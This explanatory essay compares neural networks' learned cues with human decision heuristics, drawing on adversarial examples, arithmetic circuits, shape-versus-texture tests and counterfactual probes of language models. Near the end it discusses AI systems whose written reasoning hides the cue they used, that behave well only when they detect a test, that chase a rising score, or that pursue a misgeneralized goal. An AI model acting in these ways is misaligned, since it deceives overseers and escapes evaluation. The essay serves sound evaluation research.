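Most developers use variants of plain gradient descent, called optimizers, that change the size or direction of each step. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared gradient descent with Adam, a very common optimizer, on a task where the best boundary between two classes is curved. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced one closer to the best. Networks trained with Adam also did better on datasets with misleading correlations.

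Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 models, departs further from gradient descent. The update to a layer's weights combines several directions of change, some stronger than others. Gradient descent moves farthest in the strongest directions, while Muon rescales the update to move about equally far in all of them.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes what this does in networks without nonlinear steps. Gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, taking time proportional to 1/s for a pattern of strength s. A simplified version of Muon learns all patterns at once and at the same speed, taking time proportional to √s for each. If one pattern is nine times as strong as another, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while simplified Muon takes three times as long to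 learn the strong one as the weak one.

Whether this preference helps depends on which pattern is the intended one. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position indicated the digit, then tested them on pictures without it. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent (the standard version, which uses small random batches) reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it learned the digits' shapes first. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because gradient descent then learned the pixel first.

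Learning one pattern at a time can also help a network find structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. Those trained with stochastic gradient descent could then count in steps of −2, which they had not been trained on, nearly as well as in steps of 2, but those trained with Muon could not.

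These are toy experiments, and the theory covers only a simplified Muon. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) shows that the practical version can stay within a bounded distance of gradient descent's path, so it may keep more of gradient descent's bias than the theory suggests. The pixel and counting results still hold because those experiments used the full optimizer. Simplicity bias therefore depends on training as well as architecture, and the switching points that Marty and colleagues measured with a variant of Adam might differ under another optimizer.

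### A preference among functions

Simplicity bias and fast-and-frugal heuristics can both help by lowering variance, but they respond differently to data. Tallying never changes its weights, whereas the networks in the colored-digit experiment replaced a simple rule with a longer one when there were enough data to justify it. In this respect simplicity bias is closer to the moderately strong priors that did best in Parpart and colleagues' simulations. But it can persist even when a more complex rule would be better, as it did in the networks that kept relying on a 95 percent feature.

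A more basic difference is that take-the-best specifies which information to ignore, while simplicity bias is a preference among functions. A simple function can use every input. The average brightness of a picture, for example, is easy to describe and varies smoothly, but it depends on every pixel. A complicated function can ignore ninety of its hundred inputs and combine the other ten in a very intricate way.

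The choice of simplicity measure also matters. The parity of 20 bits has a very short description, but flipping any one of the bits changes the answer, so by Peters and colleagues' measure no function of 20 bits is more complex. Paren expects the measures to agree in most cases outside specially constructed functions. Even if they do, we can't tell how many cues a network uses just from knowing that it has learned a simple function.

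## Are deep networks frugal in their use of information?

A network that has learned a simple function may still process every input it receives. Psychologists call heuristics frugal, but a rule can be frugal in four ways: it can consult few cues, search briefly, learn few values from data, or compute little for each decision. A standard deep network is frugal in none of these ways, although its output may depend on only a few of the cues it processes.

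### Four kinds of frugality

Take-the-best stops searching early and uses few cues. Tallying uses every cue but requires learning only the direction of each one, while take-the-best also requires learning their order.

Using fewer cues does not always make a decision faster. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, taught 206 people to use either take-the-best or tallying to judge which of two countries would have the higher economic output. Seven cues, marked with checks and crosses, appeared in a new order each time. Those using take-the-best responded more slowly, and with a two-second limit they followed their rule much less often. Those using tallying did as well with the limit as without it. Finding the most important cue in a shuffled list takes effort, but people can see the balance of checks and crosses at a glance. A display that removed the search and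 made the cues harder to add up reversed the result.

| | Take-the-best | Tallying | Standard deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues consulted | Few | All | All |
| Search | Stops at the first separating cue | Never stops early | Never stops early |
| Learned from data | Direction and order of cues | Direction of cues | Millions or billions of weights |
| Computation per decision | Small, but finding the best cue can take time | Small | Large, and the same for easy and hard cases |

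An image network takes in every pixel and performs the same calculations on an easy picture as on a hard one. A language model can write a longer answer to a harder question, but it runs through all its layers for each token it generates. Some designs save computation by skipping layers or using only part of their weights for a given input, but they still receive the whole input.

People, by contrast, take shortcuts when a task gets demanding. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, had people read sentences such as "The ball kicked the boy" and then answer questions about them. When the right answer was no, accuracy fell from 86.9 to 67.3 percent as the number of statements to remember rose from one to three. They also tested 24 versions of BERT, an early language model, and found that versions with fewer layers performed much like the full model. The full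 model therefore did more computation than the task needed and could not reduce it.

### Adding up local evidence

The case that networks are compensatory integrators, in which many weak cues can outvote a strong one, drew support from image classifiers that could do nothing but add up local evidence. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, called these models BagNets and trained them on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 categories. A BagNet examines each small patch of a picture separately. Its score for category c is the average

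S(c) = (1/N) Σₚ e(c, p),

where e(c, p) is the evidence for c in patch p, and N is the number of patches. The position of a patch has no influence, so five loose wheels would count as better evidence of a bicycle than an actual bicycle.

A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels from pictures of 224 by 224 had the right category among its top five choices 87.6 percent of the time. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels gave 80.5 percent, about the level of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. Some of the cues were artifacts of the dataset. The models often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold up their catch for the camera.

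Brendel and Bethge also reduced the evidence from each patch to yes or no. At suitable thresholds, accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percent of the original, so the strength of the evidence mattered little. In this form a BagNet comes close to tallying, with patches as cues, although it needs a deep network to produce each yes or no.

Ordinary networks of the time behaved this way to varying degrees. VGG-16, a popular image network, scored 90.1 percent on normal pictures and 79.4 percent on pictures scrambled into textures that many people found hard to recognize. Hiding several distant parts of a picture lowered the network's score by roughly the sum of the drops from hiding each part alone. In deeper and more accurate networks, the parts interacted more, so a simple sum predicted the drop less well.

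Later work has narrowed the claim. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut pictures into grids and shuffled the pieces. A network with basic training kept 83 percent of its accuracy with a 3-by-3 grid but only 28 percent with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces were slightly larger than the biggest BagNet patches. The network therefore relied on structures larger than those patches. The same architecture with modern training kept 62 percent with the 6-by-6 grid, and people kept 76 percent.

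A stricter test uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model that ignores arrangement cannot recognize both. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 models. The table shows four of them, with their accuracy on ImageNet when only the top choice counts, and the score that guessing would give:

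| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| Transformer trained on labeled pictures | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on pictures with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2, trained on pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| Guessing | | under 2% |

SigLIP and the ordinary transformer are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP makes far more use of arrangement. When Doshi and colleagues stopped the middle layers of DINOv2 from combining information across distant parts of the picture, its score on the pairs dropped sharply. The best recent models are therefore poorly described as adding up independent evidence from small parts of the picture. Using arrangement does not make them more frugal, because arrangement is additional information.

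### Cues too faint to notice

Networks also use cues that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photo, that someone has altered so slightly that people see no change, but a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations change real cues, although many researchers had regarded the errors as flukes.

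They describe a classifier as a weighted sum of features, where a feature f assigns a number to each input x. For labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it points to the right label on average. It is robust if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an adversary may make to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is predictive but fragile. Standard training does not distinguish it from a robust feature, because both reduce the error.

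To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each picture in a training set so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then relabeled the picture with that category. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabeled pictures and tested it on normal ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, it was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. On a version of ImageNet with fewer categories, it was right 87.9 percent of the time.

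In a harder version, each category was always given the same wrong label, so a network relying on the visible features would misclassify normal pictures. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the reduced ImageNet. The network must have learned from the faint alterations, and these must resemble patterns in ordinary pictures.

Researchers still disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a truly useful feature should also help a network learn good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had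 allowed for other causes of this kind.

One such cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The language model Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 possible pieces of text from an internal state of 4,096 numbers. As *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains, reading one feature then also picks up a little of every other active one:

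reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i,

where a is a feature's strength and v its direction. Natural inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate them in combinations that never occur naturally. Experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), on toy models and one image network, support superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples. The relabeling experiment remains good evidence that networks use faint cues, but not every successful attack depends on one.

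### A bag of arithmetic rules

Research on language models shows in more detail how a network combines many simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied whether four language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" by following a general procedure, as children do when they subtract column by column, or by recalling memorized answers.

The researchers first looked for the circuit, the part of the network that does the arithmetic. While a model processed 226 − 68, they replaced the activity of one component with its activity from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the right answer less likely and the other problem's answer more likely, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where later layers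 produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance, measured as the right answer's score relative to the highest score.

Within each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, were enough for correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues found that most of them respond to simple patterns:

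- a number or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180
- a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, as even numbers do when divided by 2
- certain digits appear in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units
- the two numbers are equal
- in division, the result is one of a few unrelated values

These patterns covered 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. Some neurons directly raise the scores of matching answers, while others respond to one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers.

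Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent. The other types still supported the right answer. Removing neurons of several types that matched the same problem lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random heuristic neurons had a much smaller effect.

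An invented example shows how overlapping rules can single out one answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68 five rules are active, and each gives one vote to every answer that fits it:

| Rule | 158 | 148 | 168 | 153 | 172 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result from 130 to 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder 3 after division by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
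| Remainder 4 after division by 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Votes | **5** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, gets five votes, and no other number gets more than three. No single rule comes close to identifying the answer, since 31 numbers fit the first one. If any one rule is removed, 158 still gets the most votes.

Suppose the first rule wrongly supports 170 to 200 instead. A heuristic like take-the-best that checked this range first would exclude 158 for good, but 158 still wins the vote by four to three. In a real model each neuron adds a different amount to each answer, so the mechanism is closer to a weighted vote than to tallying, but both are compensatory.

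The model's errors fit this description too. On average, more matching neurons activated on problems it got wrong than on those it got right, but they added slightly less to the score of the right answer. The model therefore erred because these neurons contributed too weakly, rather than because it lacked rules that matched the problem.

Nikankin and colleagues call each neuron's rule a heuristic, and each rule alone does ignore information. A range rule, for example, does not distinguish 158 from 159. The "bag of heuristics" as a whole recovers this information, and it may be more orderly than its name suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that the neurons are fragments of circuits that each work on one digit position. A neuron that responds to results from 200 to 290 would then track the higher digits, and one that responds to remainders after division by 5 would track the last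 digit. The supporting analysis is small and exploratory, so both descriptions remain possible.

In the July 2026 paper *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the same neurons also handle other notations. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as digits, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all performance, provided the researchers kept enough of them, about 100 to 500 per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance.

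Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication, while copying activity from random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit. But the copied activity may have carried the right answer, so the original fault could lie earlier, for instance in how the model reads a word problem.

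The rules are therefore not specific to one notation, but accuracy still varies with notation. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9 percent of the multiplication problems in code, 75.4 percent in digits and 65.3 percent in words. The study covered only simple calculations and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact.

### Simple behavior from a costly process

A network can use a lot of computation to compute a simple function, so someone who regards networks as frugal could argue that only behavior matters. Shah and colleagues' networks received 50 features but based their answers on one. By that standard, they were as frugal as someone who looks up a single cue.

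This reply is right about what a network's output depends on, which is what the definition of a heuristic requires. But it does not show that the network stops early or saves computation. For example, BagNets combine evidence more simply than a standard network does, yet they processed about 155 pictures per second while the standard network processed 570. The arithmetic circuit is not frugal even in its behavior, because a correct subtraction depends on every digit of both numbers.

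Even when a network's behavior looks frugal, the mechanism behind it can still matter. A person who stops at the first cue never sees the others, so unusual values in them can't affect the decision. A network processes all its input, so information that had no effect in training might affect its output later, for example through interference between overlapping features.

### Losing one cue and shifting many

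Integration protects a decision against the loss of any one cue, which is why tallying held up better than take-the-best when the strongest cue failed. But it also exposes the decision to small changes in many cues at once. In the example of 226 − 68, the vote survived one misfiring rule. If the parity rule also misfires and supports odd numbers, the wrong answer, 193, gets four votes and the correct answer, 158, gets three.

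Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyze this danger in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong cue equals y with probability 0.95, and each of d weak cues is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 weak cues, each with a mean of η = 0.03 toward the correct label, any one cue is right 51 percent of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An adversary who shifts every weak cue by 2η = 0.06 toward the wrong label moves that mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side.

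| | Follow the strong cue | Average the weak cues |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 95% correct | 99.9% correct |
| One weak cue reverses | 95% | 99.9% |
| Strong cue becomes random | 50% | 99.9% |
| Every weak cue shifts by 0.06 | 95% | 0.1% |

More data would not help, because averaging the weak cues is more accurate under the original conditions. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model any classifier with at least 99 percent accuracy can fall to 19 percent or less under such an attack. They study adversarial training as a remedy, which repeatedly finds the small change to an input that most increases the error and trains the network on the altered input. In their model, the resulting classifier is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack. Adversarial training thus leads to the answer that take-the-best would give, but the classifier is somewhat less accurate under ordinary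 conditions.

The attack is a worst case, and random disturbances would mostly cancel out across 10,000 cues. But even without an adversary, a common cause can shift many cues in the same direction. In the pneumonia study, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital it came from. A network that combined evidence from all these regions would still work well if one were missing, but a move to another hospital could change them all at once. The number of cues a network uses is therefore a poor guide to its robustness unless we also know which cues depend on the same conditions.

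## How can we find out which cues a network relies on?

To predict how a network will behave when conditions change, we need to know which cues it relies on. We can rarely tell from its accuracy on ordinary cases, because different rules often give the same answers there. Psychologists face the same problem when testing whether someone uses take-the-best or a weighted sum, and they solve it by choosing cases where the two rules give different answers.

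### Items on which the rules disagree

Suppose that a person has to pick the better of two products, A and B, from the recommendations of four testers. The testers' validities are 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, one of the sets that Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, use in their simulations. In their version of the weighted sum, each weight is the validity minus 0.5, since a tester who is right half the time is no better than a coin. The weights are therefore 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Three items are enough to tell three rules apart:

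| | Testers for A | Testers for B | Take-the-best | Weighted sum | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | A | A (0.60 to 0.05) | A (3 to 1) |
| Item 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | A | B (0.35 to 0.30) | B (3 to 1) |
| Item 3 | 1 | 3, 4 | A | A (0.30 to 0.15) | B (2 to 1) |

The first item can't distinguish the rules, however often the person answers it. People also make mistakes, so experimenters present each kind of item many times and look for the rule that mispredicts the fewest choices. If someone chooses A in 9 of 10 trials of item 1, 2 of 10 trials of item 2 and 8 of 10 trials of item 3, the weighted sum mispredicts 5 of the 30 choices, while take-the-best and tallying each mispredict 11.

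This conclusion holds only against the alternative strategies the experimenter considered. A weighted sum that uses the raw validities as weights would choose B on item 3, as tallying does, but one with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would match take-the-best on all three items.

Psychologists have drawn wrong conclusions from test items that did not distinguish between competing rules. Jekel and colleagues give the example of the priority heuristic, a noncompensatory rule for choosing between gambles. In the study that introduced it, the heuristic and an established theory made the same prediction on 89 percent of the items. The heuristic's performance dropped sharply when other researchers added more items on which the two disagreed.

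In simulations, the right strategy was identified more often from items chosen because the candidate strategies disagreed on them than from items drawn at random. Adding decision times and confidence ratings improved identification further. A standard deep network spends the same time on every case, so researchers have to look at its output probabilities or internal activity instead of decision times.

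### Shape against texture

The best-known test of this kind for image networks sets shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a style-transfer algorithm to give the object in one picture the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures in 16 categories. All four networks they tested had recognized the original objects and textures, so a network that answered "elephant" could recognize the cat in the unaltered picture.

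When people gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, the figure was 22.1 percent. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. For this network the figure was 81 percent, so the preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

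Burgert and colleagues found three flaws in the design. The texture cues also contained color and pieces of shape. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so the pictures contained more of it. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them toward shape.

They replaced the conflict with suppression, which removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy is left. A filter smoothed away fine detail but kept the edges, a grayscale version removed color, and the 6-by-6 shuffle disrupted local shape. People answered by clicking on category names. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained:

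| Removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP, trained on pictures with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Color | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias toward texture. They also found that the training data affected which cues ResNet-50 used. It depended more on color when they trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite images.

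Both results can be correct, because a conflict test shows which cue the network follows when cues disagree, while a suppression test shows which cue it needs to stay accurate. A network that had learned to use either shape or texture could follow texture in every conflict and still lose little accuracy when texture was removed. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a surface covered with many small bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle's outline could be called local shape.

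Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the conflict test's score is only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that recognizes 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent, even though the second network uses both cues far more.

The measured share of shape answers also depends on which answers the network is allowed to give. When convolutional networks could give any of their usual answers to the conflict pictures, they named the shape 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent, so most answers matched neither. When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers to a few categories, the networks named the shape 20 percent of the time and the texture 30 percent. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share of shape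 answers would be 16 percent with the usual answers and 40 percent with the restricted ones.

Their own test uses separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, and scores a network by how high it ranks the right category among all its possible answers. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 for texture preference, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. But the shapes and textures come from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries, and the result may depend on which categories were chosen. The test also measures how well a network can use each cue alone, so it doesn't show which cue the network follows when the two conflict.

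All three tests use pictures unlike the photos in the training data. Networks did badly on silhouettes and line drawings, but Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether the missing texture or the strange format caused this, which is partly why they turned to style transfer. They also note that many of their conflict pictures were hard to recognize. Shuffling has a similar problem because the pieces meet at straight edges not found in photos, and those edges may cause some of the drop to 28 percent.

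### Sentences that contradict the rule

In language, researchers can make cues conflict without producing such strange inputs. They can use a challenge set, a collection of test cases on which a suspected rule gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built one for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another.

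For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But it would then also accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

McCoy and colleagues tested this rule and two narrower ones:

| Suspected rule: a sentence implies | Training examples for and against | Validity | Case where the rule fails |
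|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | 2,158 and 261 | 0.89 | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Any unbroken stretch of its words | 1,274 and 72 | 0.95 | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Any complete grammatical part of it | 1,004 and 58 | 0.95 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

The validities, calculated from the counts, are as high as those of the best cues in the German cities task. A network that learned these rules would have been well adapted to its training data.

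Half of the challenge set's 30,000 sentence pairs agreed with the rules, and half contradicted them. Four models trained on the standard data were nearly perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10 percent on the second, where guessing would give 50 percent. BERT, the most accurate of the four, scored 84 percent on the ordinary test but 0 percent on pairs that swapped the subject and object.

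Scores this far below chance are strong evidence that the model is following something close to the suspected rule. A model that guessed would get about half the pairs right, but this one is wrong almost every time. Sentence difficulty does not explain the pattern either, because online participants were right about 76 percent of the time and did equally well on both halves.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar sentence pairs to the training data, and most of the scores became high. But when they left certain sentence types out of the added data, scores on those types improved only partly. BERT scored 0 percent on pairs in which a passive sentence did imply the second sentence, probably because the added data still included passive sentences that did not. It seems to have replaced one shortcut with another, that passive sentences imply nothing. Training on a challenge set can therefore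 make it a poor test, unless researchers keep whole types of cases out of the training data.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

To build a challenge set, an experimenter must suspect that the network follows a particular rule. Counterfactual pairs are more flexible. The experimenter takes a real input, changes one detail, and checks whether the network's output changes.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) for seven language models that decided on job interviews, loans and university admissions. Another language model read a few applications, suggested details that might matter, and wrote two versions of each application, one with a given detail and one without. The researchers counted the pairs in which only the version with the detail succeeded and the pairs in which only the version without it did. Across 2,500 loan applications,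 a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

The method's weakness is that changing a detail also changes the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they instead rephrased one sentence in each question, 14.1 percent of the answers changed, so the first figure alone is not evidence of a strong gender effect. They also repeated an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, and only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant after they allowed for rewording. A gender bias in guessing people's occupations from short biographies remained clear after this correction.

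This problem affects the loan result less, because rewording should flip about as many decisions one way as the other, and these flips cancel out when one count is subtracted from the other. An added sentence could still have a consistent effect that has nothing to do with religion, for instance by making the application seem more personal. Adding a sentence on an irrelevant topic would test for this. *RATE* (2024), which studies the networks that score answers during training, proposes reversing the first rewrite with a second. If the scores do not return to where they started, the rewriting has changed more than the intended detail.

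### Which river is longer?

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion connection weights, a task very similar to the German cities task. The questions, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, covered ten quantities, including city populations and stadium capacities. The researchers also asked each model for the numbers themselves, so they could identify wrong choices that contradicted its own numerical answers.

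Lehmann and colleagues suspected that a model might favor the item in a certain position in the question, the more popular item (measured by page views), or the item whose name is more closely associated with words like "longest". These cues overlap in ordinary questions. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is tall. The researchers therefore recorded whether each cue, and the model's own numbers, pointed to the right answer. They used the same number of questions from each of the 16 possible combinations, so that every factor was right half the time, independently of the others.

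For each factor they calculated

RR = P(correct | the factor points to the right answer) / P(correct | it points to the wrong one).

A ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. Position had the largest ratio of the three cues in every model. It was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models, so that model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose to about 1.5 in the largest models.

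Popularity is a sensible cue outside this test, and using it resembles the first step in the 1996 version of take-the-best, which is to favor a city one has heard of. Position, by contrast, had a validity of exactly 0.5 because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so a model that relied on it was not exploiting any structure in the task.

All the models would have made fewer mistakes by comparing their own numbers. A simple regression on the three cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than those numbers did. The largest models followed their numbers more often, especially when the two numbers were far apart, which made the comparison more reliable.

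This design does not force each model into one category, because a model can have a high ratio for several factors at once. However, an unmeasured cue could still influence the choices, and the ratios do not measure how many mistakes the cues cause in ordinary use, where popularity is right more than half the time.

### Shuffling features and changing internal activity

When the inputs are lists of separate features, an experimenter can shuffle one feature's values among the examples and leave the other features unchanged. The shuffled feature keeps its overall distribution but no longer predicts anything, so a drop in accuracy shows that the network was using it. Shah and colleagues used this method to show that their networks relied on just one of 50 features.

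Shuffling one feature at a time can miss a cue that appears in several places. Suppose that three marks on an X-ray each reveal the hospital, and a network relies only on the hospital that most of them indicate. If an experimenter shuffles any one mark, the other two still form a majority, so accuracy does not change. Each mark would seem not to matter, although the network uses nothing else. To discover this, the experimenter has to shuffle the marks together, which requires knowing that they carry the same information. Shuffling also creates combinations that never occur naturally, such as an X-ray with marks from two hospitals.

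Researchers can also intervene inside the network by copying internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another input that differs in one cue. Nikankin and colleagues found the arithmetic circuit in a similar way.

Changing a network's internal activity can show which information the network uses and which it merely contains. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT did well in other research on matching verbs with their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. BERT therefore probably had this information but did not use it when it scored 0 percent on the swapped sentences. We could establish this by changing the activity that represents the subject, but not from behavior alone.

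However, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention put a network into internal states that natural inputs do not produce. This can be harmless, but it can also activate circuits that play no part in the network's normal behavior, making a wrong explanation look correct. Internal interventions share this weakness with cue-conflict pictures, so researchers need to check that the altered activity stays within the range that natural inputs produce.

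### The reasons a model gives

A language model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal the cue it relied on, so reading it is not a reliable substitute for these experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the answer in that position, but their explanations never mentioned the position. When this led them to a wrong answer, they still gave detailed arguments for it.

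A model's explanation can omit a cue that affected its choice even when experimenters did not plant that cue. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model picked the television series *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and gave its popularity as the reason. The model picked the series in all 30 responses when the series was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last. Likewise, when the sentence about religion changed a loan decision, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses.

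Written reasoning can still affect the answer. In the comparisons of rivers and cities, the Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate when they reasoned first. But Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of this reasoning and found that the models often seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers, then produced numbers to support it. So a stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis that a counterfactual pair can test.

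### What would count as evidence of moderation

A long record of good behavior is weaker evidence of stable moderation than it seems. Suppose a system behaves well in 3,000 independent test cases. Its failure rate in cases of that kind could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, because a system with that rate would pass all 3,000 about 5 percent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The calculation does not apply to other kinds of cases.

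As with take-the-best and the weighted sum, more cases of the same kind would not help if the rival explanations predict the same behavior in them. Suppose an agent that writes software always stops when it has finished its task. It may have learned to stop when the work is good enough. Or it may have learned to continue as long as its score rises, if the score stopped rising in training once the task was finished. A test can separate these explanations only if the score can keep rising after the task is done, for example when the agent takes more computing time than it was given. The contrastive-belief test for reward-seeking, described in a later section, uses the same logic.

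The test must also allow extreme behavior and record how far the agent goes, which a choice between two rivers or two cities cannot do. Testers should change several conditions at once, because a single cause can shift many cues together. They should also keep some types of change out of training, as McCoy and colleagues did with their sentences.

A capable system may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use, since an artificial test may be as easy to recognize as the hospital was in the pneumonia study. A policy could then behave moderately only when it detects signs of a test. To rule this out, testers would have to make the test closely resemble real use, or find the internal activity that represents whether the system is being tested and show that altering it doesn't change the behavior.

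Finally, a result applies only to the model tested. In the colored-digit experiment, networks switched from one cue to another as the amount of training data grew. To show that moderation is stable, researchers would therefore have to run the same tests on a series of increasingly capable systems and find that their errors do not become more severe.

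## When a learned heuristic misfires, does the system break down or pursue the wrong goal?

A learned heuristic can misfire in two ways when conditions change. In a breakdown, the system loses competence and gets stuck or acts erratically. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The difference matters to the hope that heuristics will keep AI systems moderate, because a stuck system usually does limited harm, while one that still plans and navigates well can make a lot of progress toward the wrong goal.

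### One agent, two failures

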